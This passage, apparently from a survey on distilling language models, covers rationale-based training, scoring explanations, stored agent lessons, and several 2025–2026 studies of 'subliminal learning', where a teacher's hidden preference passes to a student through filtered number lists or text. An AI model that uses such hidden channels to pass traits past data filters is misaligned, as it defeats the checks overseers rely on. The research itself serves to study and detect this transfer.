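Both parts are cross-entropy losses over the words of the target text. In use, the student gives only the answer, so it is no slower than an ordinary student and doesn't need PaLM.

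The researchers used four sets of questions. Two of them, e-SNLI and ANLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. CQA covers common sense, and SVAMP covers arithmetic. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a student with 220 million parameters trained on all the available questions.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
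| Rationale and answer as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Separate tasks, rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Separate tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

A student trained with rationales needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI questions to beat a student trained on the full dataset with answers alone. It needed 25% of the questions on ANLI, 75% on CQA and 80% on SVAMP, so the saving was modest on two of the four datasets.

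A student with 770 million parameters also beat PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the questions. The student had trained on the task, while PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt, so the result doesn't mean that the student reasoned better.

The student still has to connect the reason to the answer, because the loss treats them as separate outputs. It could therefore give the right reason at the crossing and still brake for the stripes. Sharing one set of weights makes the two outputs more likely to draw on the same features, but the loss does not require it.

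Other designs connect the reason to the answer more directly. One puts the teacher's rationale in the student's input, but then the teacher has to write a new rationale for every question the student answers after training. The toxic-message classifier in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) avoids this by including the rationale only during training. The researchers acknowledge that the student then trains on one kind of input and works with another. A student that has come to rely on the rationale may perform poorly without it.

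### Writing the reason before the answer

The student can also write the rationale itself before giving its answer, as in the second row of the table above. The order matters because an explanation written after the answer can't change that answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares several arrangements but leaves the answer-first one out of its accuracy tests.

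According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard way to distil a large reasoning model is now to have the teacher write out its reasoning before its answer and train the student on both. As a side effect, students may learn to reproduce long stretches of unnecessary reasoning.

Giving the teacher's reasons isn't always worth doing. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 18 tasks, one with answers only and the other with rationales followed by answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of four sets of maths problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When the researchers repeated the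 experiment on six tasks with other students and stronger teachers, rationales still lowered accuracy on some of them.

Zhu and colleagues find that the gain depends on how hard the task is for a student trained on answers alone. Their fitted line is roughly:

```
gain in accuracy = 0.67 − 0.80 × accuracy of the answer-only student
```

The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, but its text describes larger gains on harder tasks. On this line, a student that gets 30% right from answers alone would gain about 43 points from rationales, while one that gets 95% right would lose about 9. The gain is zero at about 84%.

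The gains in maths are hard to interpret because, at test time, the student trained on rationales could work through a problem in writing, while the other had to answer at once. Some of the 40 points may come from writing out the steps rather than from learning why answers are right. Hsieh and colleagues' students all answered directly, so their gains of one to six points are a clearer measure of what learning the reasons added.

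Rationales also affected how well the students' confidence matched their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. On the five tasks where rationales helped calibration most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 before training. It fell to 0.06 for students trained on rationales and rose to 0.51 for students trained only on answers, which became greatly overconfident.

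A student that writes its reason before its answer can use the reason in the answer, but it has to produce the right reason for each new case without help. If it has learned to write "a pedestrian is near" at crossings, it must still work out which features of the scene make that sentence true.

### Scoring an explanation by what the student learns

None of these methods indicates whether one explanation is better than another. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose measuring how much an explanation helps a student predict the teacher's decisions in new cases, where the student no longer sees explanations:

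```
value of explanations =
    agreement with the teacher after training with explanations
    − agreement with the teacher after training without them
```

They compare this with graduate admissions. Applicants can study past applications and the committee's decisions, and useful explanations should help them predict later decisions. The explanation "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help, because it doesn't distinguish one applicant from another.

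Withholding the explanations at test time stops the teacher from using them to give away the answers. Otherwise, a teacher could highlight the first few words of a film review whenever its verdict was favourable and the next few words whenever it was unfavourable. A student that saw these highlights in the test could predict every verdict without learning anything about films.

Pruthi and colleagues first used film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that showed the writer's opinion. One method adds a penalty to the student's loss when its attention, the weight it gives each word, differs from the highlights. This raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0%, about half as much, with 1,200. On a question-answering task with a network as the teacher, highlights added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 with 4,000, and nothing with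 16,000. These results fit the theoretical claim that reasons reduce the number of examples a student needs, and suggest that reasons lose their value when ordinary examples are plentiful.

The researchers also compared automatic methods for choosing which words to highlight. Their teacher was a network that classified film reviews, and each method highlighted a tenth of the words. In a separate study, thirty people tried to predict the same teacher's verdicts after seeing forty reviews with highlights. The table gives the percentage of verdicts predicted correctly.

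| Highlighted words | Network student, 1,000 reviews | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | not tested |
| First or second group of words, depending on the verdict | 82.8 | not tested |
| Random | 90.6 | 75 |
| Chosen by LIME, which fits a simple model to the teacher's responses to altered text | 91.3 | 68 |
| Those the teacher's attention weighted most | 93.9 | 69 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because half of the reviews in the human test were ones the teacher had misjudged. The methods also ranked differently, with attention best for the network and random highlights best for people. Results varied so much from person to person that the human study was inconclusive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) argues that the automatic test isn't meant to reproduce what happens in a study with people, so a high score from a network student is not evidence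 that a person would learn from the explanation.

The score also depends on how the student uses the explanations. In the experiment with 600 reviews, the student reached 75.2% accuracy when it had to predict the human highlights as a second task, slightly below the 75.5% it reached without the highlights. Still, rankings of the automatic methods agreed fairly well across different students and ways of learning.

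Highlights leave the student to infer much of the reason. In one review, the writer reports that critics found a film dull and adds that "they couldn't be more wrong", words that an annotator marked as favourable. The student has to work out that "they" are the critics and that contradicting a bad opinion of the film implies a good one.

### When a teacher should explain

A teacher can also explain individual questions as the student answers them. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave a small language model, Flan-T5-Large, explanations from a larger one, Flan-T5-XL. The student answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that each require several facts. The explanations supplied relevant facts without stating the answer, so the student had to combine them. The student got 58% of the questions right with its own reasoning and 63% with the teacher's.

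Explaining everything was not the best policy. Saha and colleagues let the teacher estimate how useful each explanation would be, using a few examples of the student's answers with and without help:

```
expected utility =
    predicted chance that the student is right with the teacher's explanation
    − predicted chance that it is right with its own reasoning
```

If the teacher thinks an explanation would raise the student's chance of answering correctly from 0.4 to 0.9, the utility is 0.5. If it thinks the explanation would lower the chance from 0.9 to 0.6, the utility is −0.3 and the teacher should stay silent. With questions ranked by utility, the student's accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of them, then fell to 69% at 80% and 63% when the teacher explained them all. The teacher made mistakes, and some of its explanations replaced reasoning that would have led the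 student to the right answer.

These figures assume that the teacher knows the correct answers when it ranks the questions. When it used its own answers instead, explaining a fifth of the questions improved accuracy by at most 2 points over the alternatives. With a stronger teacher, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain for a 7-billion-parameter student was up to 5 points. So a teacher without the correct answers can sometimes tell which questions to explain, but much of the advantage in the main experiment came from having those answers.

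Saha and colleagues also tried to tailor the explanations to the student. They showed the teacher human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes, and asked it to write similar ones. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, but the gain was not statistically significant in the test with the Llama models.

Explanations can also do harm. When the researchers reversed the ranking, so that the teacher first explained the questions where its help looked least useful, the student's accuracy had fallen to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of them. In a separate test, the student scored 2 points lower when the researchers gave the teacher false explanations to imitate instead of honest ones. A larger student also got steadily worse as it received more explanations from a smaller teacher. In all these cases, the student had no reliable way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

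### Lessons kept as text

The student can also keep the teacher's explanations and reread them when it meets new questions. In a further experiment by Saha and colleagues, the large Llama teacher explained two questions in each of five rounds, and the explanations stayed in the smaller student's prompt. The student's weights did not change, so any gain came from the text in the prompt. Its accuracy on questions the teacher had not explained rose from 55% to 61.6%. With the same number of examples but no explanations, it reached 59%, and with its own explanations, its accuracy fell from round to round.

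*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats stored text of this kind as a form of distillation if it remains available after the teacher is gone. The survey distinguishes this text from knowledge in the student's weights and from knowledge in the harness, the program that runs the agent and controls, for example, when the agent must check its work.

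The main illustration is a coding agent updating a project after a new version of a library removes a function. The agent replaces the function everywhere, and a targeted test passes, but the full test suite shows that something else has broken. The agent undoes the change, adds a small piece of code that supports the new version, and runs all the tests again. The full record contains file names and commands that will never matter again. The lesson worth keeping is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the narrow tests before the full suite, and undo a change that breaks something. Another agent can use this lesson on a project with different files and a different missing function.

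Luo and colleagues point out that an agent may always use two tools in the same order because the second needs the first one's output, or just because it happened to schedule them that way. The record looks the same in both cases, which makes it hard to extract the right lesson. If the lesson includes the reason for the order, a student can change the order when the reason doesn't apply.

Reasons are especially important when something goes wrong. If a read times out, an agent can usually try again. If a write times out, the change may already have gone through, and retrying could make it twice. An agent that learned "retry after a delay" from examples of failed reads would be wrong to apply it to a failed write. AutoGuide, one of the systems in the survey, therefore stores each guideline with the conditions under which it applies.

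SKILL-KD, another of these systems, uses the student's failures to decide what to write down:

1. The student tries a task and fails.
2. The system compares its attempt with the teacher's attempt at the same task.
3. It turns the difference into a short written instruction, called a skill patch.
4. The student tries again with the instruction, and the system revises it if it doesn't help.

The last step checks whether the instruction fixes this failure, but not whether it gives the right reason. A student that ran into the pedestrian between the parked cars might receive the instruction "brake beside parked cars", which would fix that case but make the student stop needlessly on many other streets. Luo and colleagues recommend also testing the instruction on similar tasks to find out whether it needs a narrower scope or an exception.

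Agent Memory Distillation stores lessons at three levels for a small student whose weights stay fixed: outlines of whole tasks, examples of single stages, and the correct way to call each tool. The student can look up an outline when planning and a single tool call when it gets an error, without reading the teacher's entire attempt.

More detail isn't always better. Luo and colleagues describe the ideal lesson as one that improves the student as much as possible while containing as little as possible:

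```
best lesson = the one with the largest value of
              ( student's performance with the lesson − complexity of the lesson )
```

This resembles Schut and colleagues' requirement that a concept be useful and contain nothing irrelevant. For example, a team of teacher agents may hand work to one another, but a student working alone doesn't need those steps. AdaSkill, a system that turns a team's methods into skills for a single agent, is meant to leave them out. But the formula rewards performance on a particular set of tasks, so in the crossing example it would not rule out "brake for stripes".

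Storing lessons as text rather than in weights lets an engineer read, correct or delete them without retraining the student. But the student then has to interpret the text every time it acts. It must find the right lesson among many, recognise that the lesson applies, choose between lessons that conflict, and decide what "keep edits local" means in an unfamiliar project. Engineers can remove some of these decisions by building a rule into the harness, which might refuse any edit until the full set of tests has passed. The student then follows the rule whether or not it understands the reason for it.

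## Is it the meaning that passes from teacher to student?

Suppose a student that learned from the teacher's reasons brakes for the pedestrian between the parked cars, and a student that learned only from the teacher's actions does not. The first student may have learned something from the meaning of the reasons, but its training also differed in other ways. It had more text to learn from, and that text carried traces of the quirks of the model that wrote it. Either of these, or some detail of the training schedule, could have produced the gain even if the meaning of the reasons contributed nothing.

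The sceptic has to show that such side effects are large enough to matter. Some of the strongest evidence comes from students that acquired a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a language model that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. The student was the same model without the prompt. After training on these numbers, it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

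*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The students' new preference extended beyond a single word. One that had learned from a teacher that preferred cats answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The filter removed open references to the animal, but the numbers might still have contained hints of it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints by asking other language models to judge the data, and by putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers across all the answers sharply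 reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the transfer did not come only from how often each number appeared. The trait also did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, which would be surprising if the numbers had a meaning that any competent model could learn.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the last result with a theorem about one small training step. Let teacher and student start with the same weights. Learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. Let J be a table, called the Jacobian, of how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. Near the starting point, the difference the student sees is:

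```
teacher's outputs − student's outputs  ≈  J Δ_T
```

If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its own weights change by:

```
Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T
```

The dot product of the two changes measures whether they point the same way:

```
Δ_S · Δ_T = η |J Δ_T|²  ≥  0
```

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Now suppose that the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step of size ε on an owl loss L, so that Δ_T = −ε∇L. The student's owl loss then changes by about:

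```
∇L · Δ_S = −(η/ε) |J Δ_T|²  ≤  0
```

So matching the teacher's numbers makes the student prefer owls more, unless the teacher's change had no effect on those numbers. This argument doesn't depend on what the outputs mean.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is a, and its output on a number prompt is a + b. Training on owls raises the teacher's a by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only on the number output, and a step with η = 0.5 raises both of its weights by 0.05. It then matches the teacher's number output and has half of the teacher's new preference. In a model with other starting weights, the number output might depend on weights that have no effect on the preference for owls, or that weaken it.

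Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a formula for the part of the teacher's change that a student can recover from the outputs it copies:

```
recoverable change = Jᵀ ( J Jᵀ + λI )⁻¹ J Δ_T
```

The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. With λ at zero, the two-weight model gives 0.05 for each weight, as above. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. In two convolutional networks, essentially none of the confusion transferred. In a small fully connected network, the student made the mistake 41% as often as the teacher, and in a quantum neural network 95% as often. A shared starting point is therefore not enough; the outputs the student copies must also depend on the weights that matter for the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) similarly finds that the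 alignment weakens when the student matches only a few outputs.

The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small classifier. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to classify digits, while the student learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs using only images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

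At 78% of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that would improve its digit classification. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. Kitkana and Arora then repeated the training but subtracted the helpful part of each update. The student matched the spare outputs just as well, yet its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This intervention shows that the slight alignment caused the learning. A student can therefore learn a skill from data in which no person could find a trace of it, although this network was very small and the researchers warn that other settings may differ.

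### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues suspected that the effect in language models came from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how many directions the change can take. In their experiments, transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones and weak again at high ones. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser.

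In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues trace the first pattern to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With about 26,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. The researchers chose the rates that gave the most transfer, so their figures are best cases rather than what an engineer should expect by default.

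One proposed explanation is that acquiring a love of cats is a simple change that accounts for many of the lists at once. A student that can change freely may memorise the lists. If its freedom is limited, or there are too many lists to memorise, it tends to find the simple change. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting values also increased transfer, although engineers often use them to prevent side effects.

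Nief and colleagues also report a finding that doesn't depend on LoRA's rank. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. A person who loved wolves wouldn't lose that preference when a line of text was removed, so these students had learned something narrower than the word "preference" suggests.

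### How much meaning do the numbers contain?

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of the model's weights, so prompts about similar animals, such as tigers and lions, need not lead to similar numbers. They reason that adding random noise to the weights should create more accidental links and strengthen the effect. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the average change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They accept that this doesn't prove noise is the only cause.

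Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found more order than that. They trained students on the outputs of teachers with 30 different traits of one kind, such as favourite colours, and measured how each teacher changed the student's preference for all 30:

```
transfer(z, z') = average over questions of
                  ln( student's probability of answering z' after training on teacher z
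                      / its probability before training )
```

A teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first in about a quarter of cases, compared with the one in thirty expected if the 30 traits were ranked at random. Related traits gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 settings the researchers tried. This held for numbers, chemical symbols, solutions to maths problems and code.

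Zhao and Zhong also compared how the traits changed the teacher's choice of number or symbol. Traits that changed this choice in more similar ways tended to raise each other more in the student, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72. The comparison includes each trait paired with itself, which pushes the correlations up, but it is still evidence against the idea that similar traits affect the numbers in unrelated ways. The two findings may be compatible. The link between greenness and a particular number could be accidental, and emerald could have the same link because the model represents emerald and green in similar ways.

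Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, went further and recovered the trait in words. Suppose the teacher wrote its numbers with the prompt s*, and a researcher tests how well the same model predicts them with some other prompt s. The expected loss is:

```
loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's answers
          + average KL( model with prompt s*, model with prompt s )
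```

The first term is the same for every s, and the second is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. With enough data, then, no prompt predicts the numbers better than the one that produced them. Searching through all possible prompts is impossible, so Hu and colleagues approximate the search with a method called SALVE:

1. They replace the system prompt with 128 lists of adjustable values and train these values to predict the numbers.
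2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. They sample many possible sentences, keep those that best predict the numbers, and extend them one sentence at a time.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for one earlier method and none for seven others. For cat data, it produced a prompt about an assistant "with a profound love for cats". It recovered traits even when training on the data had not changed the student. Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to how the student was trained, and some of these models did acquire the trait when the training was changed, for example by adjusting only the values that represent each word.

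The numbers look meaningless to a person and to another model that inspects them quickly, but they contain enough information for the original model to state the trait in plain English. Whether the trait's meaning is "in the data" therefore depends on who reads the data. The student can also acquire more than a habit of writing one word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained a text-and-image model on numbers alone, and the model's representations of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's trait. An image generator that used this student to interpret its instructions also drew the animal more often. Most of those experiments used a single model, and when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, the shift may partly reflect a change in sentiment rather than the concept.

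### Transfer between different models

If transfer depended entirely on shared weights, an engineer could prevent it by choosing a student from another model family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested for this dependence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose training histories are public. For each base model, they also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. They then counted the students that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control did.

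| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

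All of these shares are far above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The medians leave out the students that showed no clear effect, and many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues examined how the preference was transmitted by replacing every number in the lists with a random draw. The draws matched only how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, while in OLMo models only 5% to 36% did. The earlier shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano therefore doesn't hold for every model, and in some of them the teacher's tendency to favor certain numbers accounts for most of the transfer.

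When the researchers used on-policy distillation instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was partly overt, because the biased teacher ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely next words over a hundred times as often as the original model did, even in text unrelated to animals. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer within the same model fell sharply, and transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared.

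In another experiment, called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions while holding a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom. A program and a language model then remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Such preferences can pass between model families. But Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often identify. In that case the sceptic's explanation fails, because the student learned from the meaning of text that the filter had missed.

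### Staged Semantic Distillation

Unlike the example of owls and numbers, the method Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built in *Staged Semantic Distillation* is designed to transfer meaning. They also checked whether the meaning was responsible for the method's results.

The teachers were 200 language-model agents in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. On each of 102 trading days, an agent looked up news and market indicators and wrote an analysis of the day. It then wrote a rationale and chose to buy or sell in each of five rounds. One run took 203,100 calls to a language model. The student is a network of 13.2 million parameters that uses no language. A separate, frozen model turns each of the teacher's texts into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The student learns to produce vectors close to the teacher's at each stage and to choose the same action.

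After training, the student must work from its own earlier vectors, which contain mistakes the teacher's did not. A method called scheduled self-history, similar to DAgger's remedy, prepares it for this. During training, the student's own analysis replaces the teacher's half of the time, and its own rationales and past actions replace the teacher's 35% of the time.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the vectors an agent's student was reading with those of another agent. When the other agent had made the opposite decision, 64.7% of the student's decisions changed, compared with 12.8% when the other agent had made the same decision. The student clearly uses the vectors, but the test doesn't show how much of the teacher's analysis it uses, since a vector that conveyed only "buy" or "sell" would produce a similar difference. The teacher's analysis largely determines its decision. When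 the researchers reran the teacher with its recorded analysis, its new decisions matched the recorded ones about 94% of the time, compared with about 79% when it had to write a new analysis.

The second test compared whole students by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of the teacher's purchases and the share of its sales that the student gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The student averaged 0.7776 over five training runs when working from its own history. A version trained without the vectors from earlier rounds and days averaged 0.7552. The 2.2-point difference does not by itself show that the teacher's reasoning helped.

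However, the second version had also lost the part of the schedule that applied to those vectors. Niu and colleagues therefore trained students whose history had the same form but the wrong content. In the shuffled version, each agent's past analyses and rationales were replaced with another agent's from the same day and round. In the constant version, every value was the average over the training data. They trained all three versions with and without the schedule.

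| Content of the history | With the schedule | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.7783 | 0.7193 | 5.9 |
| Another agent's | 0.7816 | 0.7591 | 2.3 |
| Constant | 0.7857 | 0.7534 | 3.2 |

With the schedule, the students given the wrong content or none did at least as well as the student given the right content, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The schedule accounted for the improvement in all three rows. In the constant version, the past vectors held no information, so the schedule helped only by giving the student practice with its own past actions.

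The table also shows that the content had an effect. Without the schedule, the student with the agent's own history did worst, probably because it had learned to rely on the teacher's careful analyses and then had to use its own poorer ones. The other two students had nothing worth relying on. So the schedule helped the student with real content most, partly by preventing that content from doing harm.

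The result was different when the researchers supplied the teacher's recorded texts throughout the test. The student with the right content scored 0.8311 on average, against 0.7857 with shuffled content and 0.7914 with constant content. Niu and colleagues conclude that engineers should work on the schedule first and not assume that the content will help in deployment. Their evidence comes from one simulator and one recorded run, and each result without the schedule comes from a single training run. Still, the swap shows that the student's decisions depend on the teacher's meaning, although its measured improvement in deployment came from something else.

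### Structure and content in worked reasoning

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained a large student model on about 17,000 long worked solutions, and also on solutions they had damaged in different ways. Training on solutions with wrong final answers gave accuracy only 3.2% lower than training on correct ones. Removing words typical of reasoning also made little difference, but deleting or reordering steps reduced accuracy much more. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect.

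The sceptic can cite this result because it suggests that students learn a format for solving problems, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back, rather than the teacher's particular reasons. But the student was a large model that had presumably already seen most of the mathematics, so the demonstrations would have had little to teach it except how to use what it knew. A student that didn't know area is length times width might depend much more on the content of the demonstrations.

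Structure and content are also harder to separate than the experiment suggests. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps. Reordering the steps changes more than their layout, because a step containing "therefore" is now presented as following from a different step. Logical order is part of what an argument means, so a student sensitive to it is responding to at least some of the meaning.

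### Telling meaning apart from other channels

These results are compatible with the view that meaning passes from teacher to student. They show that other channels exist, but not that meaning contributes nothing. A student that acquires a preference for owls from numbers has learned without a meaningful lesson, but it might still learn something from the meaning of a lesson about owls. The results do support a weaker sceptical claim, that a gain by itself, such as the one to six points that rationales added for Hsieh and colleagues' students, can't show which channel produced it.

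An experiment can separate them if it includes a student whose lessons are the same in every respect except that they belong to the wrong cases. The total gain then divides into two parts:

```
effect of the content   = score with the right lessons − score with shuffled lessons
effect of the rest      = score with shuffled lessons  − score with no lessons
```

In Niu and colleagues' experiment, when the student worked from its own history, the content contributed −0.5 points and the rest contributed 2.7. When the teacher's texts were available, the content contributed 4.5 points and the rest 0.1. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same student and lessons, depending on which test they used.

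If a program shuffled reasons across all the scenes in the crossing example, "a pedestrian is near" would be paired with open-road scenes where the teacher accelerated. The student would learn falsehoods, which might leave it worse off than a student given no reasons, and the first line of the formula would overstate what good reasons add. It is fairer to shuffle only among scenes where the teacher did the same thing for different reasons, such as braking for a pedestrian, a red light or a stopped car. This keeps each reason compatible with the action and breaks only its link to the scene.

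Shuffling alone can't rule out a subliminal channel because it may also destroy the hidden pattern, as it did with the numbers in the GPT-4.1 nano experiment. Other controls address this limitation.

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from a copy of the teacher without the trait or skill | The specific lesson | The style and format of that model's text |
| Another model rewords the lessons | Most of the hidden pattern | The meaning |
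| A student from an unrelated family | Most of the effect of shared weights | The lessons themselves |

Rewording is the most useful of these because it does the opposite of shuffling. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which paraphrasing the teacher's data destroyed the subliminal signal. If a gain remains after rewording but disappears after shuffling, the meaning of the lessons is the best explanation. If it disappears after rewording, the student was probably responding to the teacher's quirks.

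An even more direct test is to change the meaning of the teacher's reasons and predict how the student will act. A program could replace "a pedestrian is near" with "there are stripes ahead" in the teacher's reasons, leaving the scenes, actions, text length and training schedule unchanged. Both versions are true of every crossing in training. If a student trained on the original reasons then brakes for the person between the parked cars, and one trained on the altered reasons does not, the difference must come from what the words mean to the student.

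## Does the student act better in situations it was not trained on?

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell argued that the reward describes a task more compactly than the policy does, and transfers better to new conditions. For a taxi that must reach the station in a town with 200 junctions, the policy has to give a turn for every junction, while the reward only has to identify the station. If the council closes a bridge, the policy still sends the taxi towards it from every junction whose route crossed it. The reward is still correct, so a taxi that has the reward and an up-to-date map can plan a new route.

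A student that sees only the taxi's turns can't determine the reward from them alone. Ng and Russell showed that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. The turns would also fit a reward for reaching the café next to the station, which would lead to different turns if the café moved. So a student that infers a goal from examples has to choose among several that fit, as a student that copies decisions does with rules.

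Those who favour copying the teacher's behaviour would add training examples where the rules the student might have learned lead to different actions. This works if someone can think of those cases in advance. Others would teach the student reasons, goals or concepts, which they expect to determine the right choice even in cases nobody thought of.

### Explanations that pick out one feature

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations can settle such a choice for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agent enters a room with four objects and has to pick the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. The irrelevant features come in pairs, for example two pentagons and two triangles, so the agent has to compare all four objects to find the unique one.

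During training, a program gives the agent explanations in words. Some describe the object in front of the agent before it chooses, and others identify afterwards the features that made the choice right or wrong. The agent learns to predict these explanations as a second output, just as Hsieh and colleagues' students learned to predict rationales. It doesn't need the explanations during the test.

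In the main experiment on new situations, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to see. Three other groups received explanations during training that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture, and each group chose by the feature in its explanations more than 85% of the time.

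The three groups in this comparison had the same rooms, rewards, network and form of explanation, and differed only in the reasons they were given. The change is similar to replacing "a pedestrian is near" with "there are stripes ahead" in the crossing example, and the result matched the prediction of the reasons view. The evidence comes from three training runs per group.

The experiment had one advantage over the crossing, which was that the agent could learn what "red" meant. The correct object was always unique in all three ways, but the particular colours, shapes and textures varied independently between episodes, so a red object was sometimes square and sometimes not. The agents began with no knowledge of language, so they had to learn the words from the same rooms in which they learned the task.

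Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In a harder version of the task, only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had three practice rounds to discover which. It could use a wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture, then pick an object and see whether it earned a reward. In the fourth round the wand didn't work, and a correct choice earned ten times as much. Agents that had learned to predict explanations could solve these episodes, while agents trained on rewards alone could not learn to.

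Lampinen and colleagues included the kind of shuffled control that Niu and colleagues later used. Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms gave no benefit in any task where the researchers tried them. With explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done, agents learned more slowly on the basic task and did not learn the task with the wand at all. So the gain did not come merely from more text to predict. When only position or colour ever mattered, though, agents learned just as quickly without explanations.

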